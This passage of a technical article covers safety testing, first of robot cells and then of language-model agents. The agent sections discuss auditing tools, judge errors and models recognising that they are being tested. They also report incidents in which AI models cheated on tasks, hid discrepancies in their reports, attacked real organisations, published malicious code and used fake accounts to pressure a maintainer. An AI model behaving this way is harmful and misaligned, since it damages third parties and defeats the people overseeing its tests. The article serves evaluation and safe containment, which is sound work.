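The numbers in the first row do not add up. The earlier paper by Huck and colleagues gives 22 confirmed sequences for that row, and with that figure the row adds up. For the gearbox station without safeguards, the earlier paper gives 44 confirmed sequences and 39 false alarms. It does not include the light curtain.

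At the station with the start button, simulation alone misses almost all the unsafe sequences. By the formulas for random search, 500 random runs should find, on average, fewer than one of the known unsafe sequences. With the same budget, the two-layer analysis can simulate each of its 22 sequences 22 times.

The difference is much smaller at the gearbox station without safeguards, where random search would find up to about 42 of the 56 known unsafe sequences. The two-layer analysis can find at most the 45 on its list. Its advantage there probably comes from running each listed sequence six times at different settings, which catches sequences that are dangerous only at some settings.

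The cut from 17,441 sequences to 22 is probably exaggerated. According to the thesis, both numbers refer to sequences of up to twelve actions, but the paper says that the 22 lead to a collision within ten events. Tracing the printed automata gives about 20 sequences that reach a collision within ten actions and more than 120 within twelve, so the 22 were probably limited to ten actions. If so, they leave out the case in which the worker forgets to stop the robot. A limit of twelve would still leave fewer than one in 100 of the feasible sequences to simulate, so the saving in simulation time would remain large.

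### An elbow on the start button

The 11 missed alarms at the gearbox station are a fifth of the unsafe sequences known there. In one case, the worker leaned over to reach for the workpiece and accidentally pressed the start button with an elbow. The robot started and could hit the worker's head or hands. In the formal model, the robot could start only if the worker chose the action "press button". The simulator represented the worker's body, including the elbows, and the position of the button, so the accident could happen without anyone having thought of it.

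Pessimistic modelling does not prevent this kind of omission. It can compensate for an unknown force or delay, but only if the analyst knows that the quantity matters. Here the model left out the whole interaction.

One missed alarm at the station with the start button is weaker evidence that the formal list was nearly complete, because ten random searches of 500 runs try only about a quarter of the 17,441 sequences. Tree search tried some others, but the sequences that neither method simulated could easily include more unsafe ones.

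The false alarms arose because the formal model does not represent time. A light curtain prevents a collision by stopping the robot early enough, so the model produced the same 83 alarms with the curtain as without it. Simulation failed to confirm 70 of them. The list was still useful, because 16% of its sequences were unsafe, compared with 4% of all feasible sequences.

Some of these 70 may be real. Each search divides 500 runs among 83 sequences, so each sequence gets six runs, or 60 over ten searches with randomly drawn speeds and positions. After 60 safe runs, a sequence could still be unsafe at up to about 5% of its settings. Before dismissing an alarm, an analyst should at least try the extreme settings. Huck's rule for choosing settings does this by starting with the maximum value of every parameter, because fast movements leave the robot less time to react.

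### Systems that nobody can model

The two-layer analysis takes more work to prepare than a simulation-only search because it needs automata for the robot and the safety rule. The combined model of the gearbox station has 161 states and 367 transitions. Huck and colleagues warn that a condition added to one automaton can accidentally block an event in another, which would silently remove dangerous sequences from the list.

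The larger obstacle is a black-box component, such as a neural network or compiled software from another company. Huck recommends simulation alone in such cases. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, states more generally that searching for a violation requires fewer assumptions about the system than proving that there is none, but gives weaker guarantees.

A program can also learn the automaton by testing the system, a method known as black-box checking. The program sends inputs to the system, records the outputs and builds a draft automaton consistent with them. A model checker then searches the draft for a route to a violation. If it finds one, the program tries the inputs along that route on the real system. Either the violation occurs, which reveals a bug, or the draft is wrong and the program corrects it. If the draft contains no violation, the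 program runs more tests to look for differences between the draft and the system.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tested a program that learns a model of a system and checks each draft of it for violations. They used 77 models of real network protocols and embedded controllers. Where the program could learn the full model, checking every draft found violations with 3.4% of the queries needed when checking only the finished model. In a set of difficult industrial problems, it found 94% of the violations without learning the full model.

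These systems had a fixed list of possible inputs and always responded to them in the same way, unlike a neural network that steers from camera images. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that, for systems with continuous signals, the tool FalCAuN first divides time and signal values into steps and then learns an automaton. Steps that are too coarse can hide a failure, just as large areas caused errors in Huck's formal model. Pellen and colleagues add that a tester can never be sure a learned model is correct without strong assumptions, such as a known maximum number of states. The method therefore helps testers find bugs faster but does not prove that none remain.

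### Dividing the budget between both methods

Since the formal model and the simulator miss different hazards, Huck and colleagues suggest splitting the budget between the two-layer analysis and a simulation-only search. They did not test this, but the published counts give an idea of what it would achieve.

At the gearbox station without safeguards, 250 runs would be enough to test each of the 83 listed sequences three times. The other 250 runs could go to the 283 unlisted sequences, drawn at random without repeats. This would cover 88% of them and find about ten of the 11 missed alarms, if those were unsafe at every setting. Excluding the listed sequences from the draw is important, because otherwise almost a quarter of the random runs would go to sequences that the formal model had already selected.

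At the station with the start button, 250 random runs would cover only 1.4% of the unlisted sequences. A guided search makes more sense there, and Huck proposes starting a tree search with the formally listed sequences already in its tree. The search could move away from a listed sequence, for example by replacing one action, and find dangers missing from the formal model. But it might also stay with the high-scoring sequences it was given, much as tree search settled on the wrong side of the safety mat. Keeping some runs for a tree search that starts empty would reduce that risk.

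### Stopping when coverage is high enough

Without a formal list, testers often measure coverage, which is how much of the search space the runs have reached. Corso and colleagues describe two geometric measures of coverage. Dispersion is the size of the largest gap between tests. Star discrepancy is the largest difference between a region's share of the tests and its share of the space. If 80% of the tests lie in one half of the space, the star discrepancy is at least 0.3.

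The largest gap is hard to calculate in many dimensions, so testers can use an average over a grid instead. With n grid points, a spacing of δ and a distance dⱼ from grid point j to the nearest test, coverage is

C = 1 − (1/n) × Σ min(dⱼ, δ)/δ

Suppose the grid points are walking speeds of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 metres per second, and the tests used 1.0, 1.25 and 1.6. The distances from each grid point to the nearest tested speed are 0, 0.05, 0.15 and 0, which average 0.05. Dividing this average by the grid spacing of 0.2 gives 0.25, so coverage is 75%.

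Testers can also measure coverage over the simulator's states, but it may never approach 100%, because they cannot bring about every state. Corso and colleagues therefore also describe stopping when more runs barely increase coverage. This rule can end a guided search too early, because coverage also stops growing when the search is stuck at a local optimum.

A search is less likely to stop too early if two indicators must both pass their thresholds. In *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025), a search for dangerous cut-ins over three parameters checked two indicators every 250 samples. One passed its threshold of 0.9 several times while the search was still inadequate according to a reference grid, but the search continued because the other indicator was still too low. It stopped at 2,750 samples, by which point the reference value had also reached 0.9.

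Faulty simulations can also raise coverage. In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose 100 runs from a pool of 1,219 simulated traffic events. In this pool, 690 of the events were artefacts of the simulation rather than failures of the driving software.

| Runs chosen for | Coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 24% | 17 | 58 |
| Risk only | 9% | 100 | 0 |
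| Coverage, risk and validity (WM-Cov) | 23% | 99 | 0 |

WM-Cov recommends stopping when coverage has almost stopped growing, new kinds of valid failure have stopped appearing and the failure-rate estimate is precise enough. A simplified version of this rule stopped after 66 runs on a second pool, which Cui and colleagues built to include misleading runs. Choosing runs for coverage alone took 109. WM-Cov is given a score for how likely each run is to be an artefact, so its success in avoiding artefacts depends on that score being right. Testers without such a score should check failures before counting them towards coverage.

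### Why full coverage is not enough

Even complete coverage leaves the behaviour between tested points largely unknown. In the example with four walking speeds, four tests would give 100% coverage without including 1.3 metres per second. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, found this problem with a surgical robot that withdraws a needle from an eye. They divided the needle's possible starting positions into a grid of cells, but reaching every cell did not reveal every behaviour within them. They recommend combining systematic coverage with random and genetic search.

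A finer grid reduces the gaps, but the choice of spacing remains arbitrary. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give this as one reason why scenario tests of driverless cars have no credible stopping rule. They also point out that the probability of a crash remains unknown even at 100% coverage. Finding more bugs may not make a car much safer either. In large IBM software systems, over 60% of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, so fixing many of them may help less than fixing one fault that often causes failures.

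*Part-X* directly estimates the probability that unsafe behaviours exist and the share of the space they occupy. It divides the space into regions, fits a separate Gaussian process to the risk scores in each, and classifies a region as safe or unsafe once the predictions are clear enough. It keeps splitting and sampling the regions that remain uncertain. The estimates are more informative than a coverage figure, but the statistical model can still miss a very small unsafe area between the samples.

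If the runs are independent random draws, a tester can also estimate how likely the next run is to show a new type of hazard. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If 200 random runs of a robot cell show several types of collision, three of them only once, the chance that the next run shows a new type is about 3/200, or 1.5%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends this idea to the operating conditions of machine-learning systems and also counts conditions that appear in the data but too rarely for the system to be reliable in them.

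The estimate does not apply to a guided search, which chooses its runs based on what earlier ones found. Software testers have had the same problem with fuzzing. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites research showing that existing estimates considerably understate the risk from undiscovered bugs in guided fuzzing. It also cites a method that corrects predictions of future coverage for this bias. Until similar corrections have been tested on robots and vehicles, testers should calculate the estimate from the random runs alone.

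Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said their companies decide when to stop testing driverless vehicles by combining fixed requirements, coverage, accumulated driving data, comparisons with human drivers and their own judgement. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a component breaking down, gives a formula for how far a vehicle must drive without a hazardous event, applying the zero-failure calculation to distance. But *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the result is valid only if the test drives sufficiently cover the relevant hazardous scenarios, including the unknown ones. Testers therefore also need to justify their choice of routes, however many kilometres the vehicle has driven.

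## Applying the search to agents built on language models

A language model becomes an agent when a developer gives it tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and lets it work through a task in many steps. Testers can search for unsafe behaviour in such an agent much as they would in a robot. A second language model simulates the people the agent deals with and the output of its tools, and a third rates the transcript.

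| Part of the search | Robot cell | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Robot, sensors and fences | Model, its instructions and its tools |
| Tester | Simulated worker | Simulated user and environment |
| Scenario | Starting positions | Task, background documents and permissions |
| Behaviour | Steps, reaches and walking speed | Messages and tool results |
| Safety specification | Limit on contact or force | Written rubric for a judge |
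| Risk score | Distance or force | The judge's rating, for example from 1 to 10 |

Suppose a company wants to test an agent that pays invoices, and any payment above £10,000 needs a manager's approval. In the scenario, a £12,000 invoice is overdue. The tester plays both an impatient colleague and an approval system that does not respond. The run is unsafe if the agent pays without approval or reports an approval it never received.

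The search is harder than in a robot cell because the tester's actions are texts, and there are too many possible texts to list. Judging the agent's behaviour also requires interpreting a rubric, not just comparing a force with a limit. The agent usually answers the same message differently each time because the software draws each word from a probability distribution, so one safe answer does not show that a message is safe.

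### What repeated sampling can establish

If 1,000 randomly drawn prompts each get one safe answer, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the share of unsafe answers. A service that answers a million such prompts a day could still give about 3,000 unsafe answers a day. A thousand safe answers to a single prompt give the same limit, but only for that prompt.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt. They measure its elicitation probability, which is the share of answers to that prompt that show the unwanted behaviour. Like a risk score, it distinguishes between prompts that all produced a safe first answer. They use it to extrapolate from random draws instead of steering a search:

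1. Draw between 100 and 1,000 prompts and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives a forecast for the worst of n prompts.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. If these scores follow a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of about 10^(−2.25), or 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^(−1.69), or 2%. A tester who took one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would very probably have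 seen nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

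Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which a computer can calculate without sampling. In a smaller test with sampled answers, 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

In the experiment closest to agents, Jones and colleagues gave the model 100,000 sets of instructions, each with a different job and personality, and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. However, they warn that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended situations.

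The forecasts extended to at most a thousand times the size of the test set, and they assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the tester did, which is false when attackers adapt to the model. Testing agents can also take too long. If a run takes ten hours, 100 repeats of each of 100 scenarios take 100,000 hours, so this method suits short exchanges much better than long tasks.

### Models that audit other models

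Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates the tester's work. A researcher writes a seed instruction that describes a situation and what to look for. An auditor model fills in the details, plays the user and the tools, and chooses each message based on what the tested model just did. A judge model then scores the transcript for qualities such as deception. In the first release, Anthropic used 111 seed instructions on 14 models and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic says Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of each of its Claude models since Sonnet 4.5.

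Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seeds to 181. For each tested model, two auditor models each ran every seed once, which gave 362 transcripts. Three judges scored each transcript, which gave 1,086 scores.

Petri is only partly a risk-guided search. The auditor adapts to the agent during a conversation, much as a trained virtual worker reacts to a robot, but the scores do not automatically change later conversations, because every model gets the same seeds. Researchers read the transcripts and rewrite by hand the seeds that did not work. The Petri 2.0 comparison has no unguided baseline, such as a fixed script for each seed, so it does not measure how much the auditor's adaptation helps.

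This design covers many situations but tests each one very little. If a seed provokes misconduct in 1% of runs, two runs have a 2% chance of showing it. As with guided driving tests, the share of bad runs is not a failure rate. Anthropic says the scores are mainly meaningful for comparing models, since their absolute level depends on how many seeds could provoke a given behaviour, which is largely arbitrary.

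Unlike Petri, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) starts with one behaviour that the researcher names, then generates many scenarios to measure how often it appears and how severe it is. The paper reports results for four behaviours on 16 models. The tool's ratings correlated strongly with labels assigned by hand. It also reliably distinguished ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave, which play the same role as planted hazards in a robot cell. Bloom is therefore better than Petri for measuring a known problem, but worse for discovering a new one.

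Jones and colleagues compared a form of guidance with simpler choices. Their tester had a fixed computing budget and could generate prompts with either of two models, one of which needed 10 to 100 times as much computing per prompt as the other. A forecast from a small random sample of each model's prompts picked the better model in 63% of 223 settings. Always picking the model that was better more often would have been right in 54%. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right in 79%. The gain is modest, but the forecast needs only a small sample from each model.

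### Errors by the judge

Unlike a force limit, a judge model sometimes misclassifies behaviour. Suppose it reads 1,000 transcripts, ten of which contain misconduct. It catches nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 990, or about 20. Only nine of its 29 flags are then correct, and the apparent rate of misconduct is 2.9% instead of 1%.

A tester who has measured both error rates on hand-labelled transcripts can correct the estimate:

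true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.029 − 0.02)/(0.9 − 0.02), or about 1%. If the tester had estimated the false-alarm rate at 1% instead of 2%, the result would have been 2.1%. When misconduct is rare, the estimate depends more on the judge's false-alarm rate than on the agent's behaviour, so the hand-labelled sample must contain plenty of harmless transcripts to measure that rate.

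The result can also depend on what the tester decides to count. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task did not allow. METR detected such cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating.

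People also make mistakes when they check the judge. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in which an automatic grader marked some runs as cheating. peralice skimmed those runs and at first took the flags for false positives. The model's explanations described acceptable solutions, but a closer look showed that the numbers in its code differed from those it had reported, and the grader was right.

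Judges that read the agent's reasoning can be misled in the same way. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, which works much like a judge, over transcripts in which Claude models had attacked real computer systems. In the most serious case, the monitor flagged about 1% of actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. In another case, it flagged the behaviour only because the model had stated the harm. A tester should therefore run the judge on each transcript both with and without the reasoning, and examine any transcript where the verdicts differ.

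Using several judges helps if their errors differ. In Petri 2.0, one of the three judges, GPT-5.1, was also one of the two auditors, so it rated conversations it had conducted itself. A guided search makes any consistent error worse because it keeps returning to whatever the judge overrates, just as it keeps returning to a fault in a physics simulator.

### Recognition of the test

A robot's controller responds the same way to a simulated worker and a real one if the sensor readings match. A language model can often tell from the content that it is in a test, and may then act differently. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines new models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may not have acted on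 that thought, so the 96% figure does not measure how far the test results are wrong.

Failure rates measured in simulation could be very wrong if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and misbehaves in 1% of those, but misbehaves in 20% of the tests it does not recognise. The measured rate would be 4.8%, while the rate in real use, where nothing looks like a test, would be 20%.

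peralice measured the effect directly by adding one line to a task that tempts the agent to cheat. The line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and its author calls it tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, which suggests that its low cheating rate on obvious traps overstates its good behaviour elsewhere.

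Recognising an evaluation can also make a model look worse than it does in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the evaluation's purpose. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose substantially changed its success rate, and telling it a wrong purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction.

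The two results are compatible, because the line in peralice's experiment also revealed what the benchmark measured. A tester can check for this effect by running part of the search twice, with and without a statement of the test's purpose. If the failure rate changes, the result without the statement is a poor guide to real use.

Anthropic reports that a judge linked Mythos 5.2's recognition that it was being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity had reviewed each transcript. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because without knowing the direction of the effect, a reader cannot tell whether to adjust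 the published misconduct rates upwards or downwards.

More realistic tests make models less likely to say they are being tested. In Petri 2.0, researchers added concrete names and background to the seeds, and used a classifier to make the auditor rewrite implausible messages. On Claude models, the rate at which the model said it was in a test fell by a median of 21.7% with the new seeds, 37.2% with the classifier and 47.3% with both. Models may also recognise a test without saying so, and Anthropic has no firm evidence of how much the changes reduce that.

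Making the scenarios more realistic also led several models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because the opportunities came later in the conversation, among mundane material, and the models missed them. A lower score can therefore mean that the agent never noticed the opportunity. Some clues that the scenario is a test also have to stay, since a test of how an agent uses unusual authority must give it that authority.

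### Leaks from the test environment

Unlike a simulated worker, an agent with working tools can affect real systems if the test environment has a gap. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In the tests, the model had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

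Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model checked whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped the attack when it recognised its mistake, but it continued in most repeats started from earlier points in the run.

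Even if such leaks are rare in individual runs, a large search may still be likely to include one. The first three incidents involved six runs out of roughly 141,000, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a search of 20,000 runs would have a 57% chance of including at least one leak. This estimate is rough because four of the six runs were repeats of the same exercise.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning repeatedly called the internet a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation in September 2026 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only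 when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence to suit its task.

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos instead treats the disclosure as a containment problem, to which long-established security principles apply. Both explanations can be true, since a sealed environment would have prevented the harm and a better-behaved model would have stopped.

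AISI had its own incident that month, in a test where it had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

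These incidents raise the question of whether any such search should count a harmful action as unsafe when the agent says it believes that nothing is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating such an action as important evidence of a failure. In the paper's replications, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated, and often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Anthropic is more cautious about its own replications, because a model that correctly spots a badly disguised simulation is less worrying. It is better for a search to count these runs as unsafe and record the agent's stated belief separately, because the leaks show that an agent may express the same belief about real systems.

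Anthropic's auditing before release found no sign of behaviour this severe. Its tests had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real, so repeating them would not have helped. When Anthropic later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the test.

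Another replication simulated an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on the company Hugging Face. None of the eight production models tested repeated the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks repeated it in 38% of runs, which shows that the test can detect the behaviour. If the error bar of 26% to 52% is a 95% interval, it implies about 50 runs, and zero failures in 50 runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%.

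AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, and argues that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Before starting a search, a tester should check from inside the environment that no outside connection works, rather than rely on the configuration file or the prompt. A separate program should then stop any run that makes an outside connection, because an agent may work for many hours before anyone reads the transcript.
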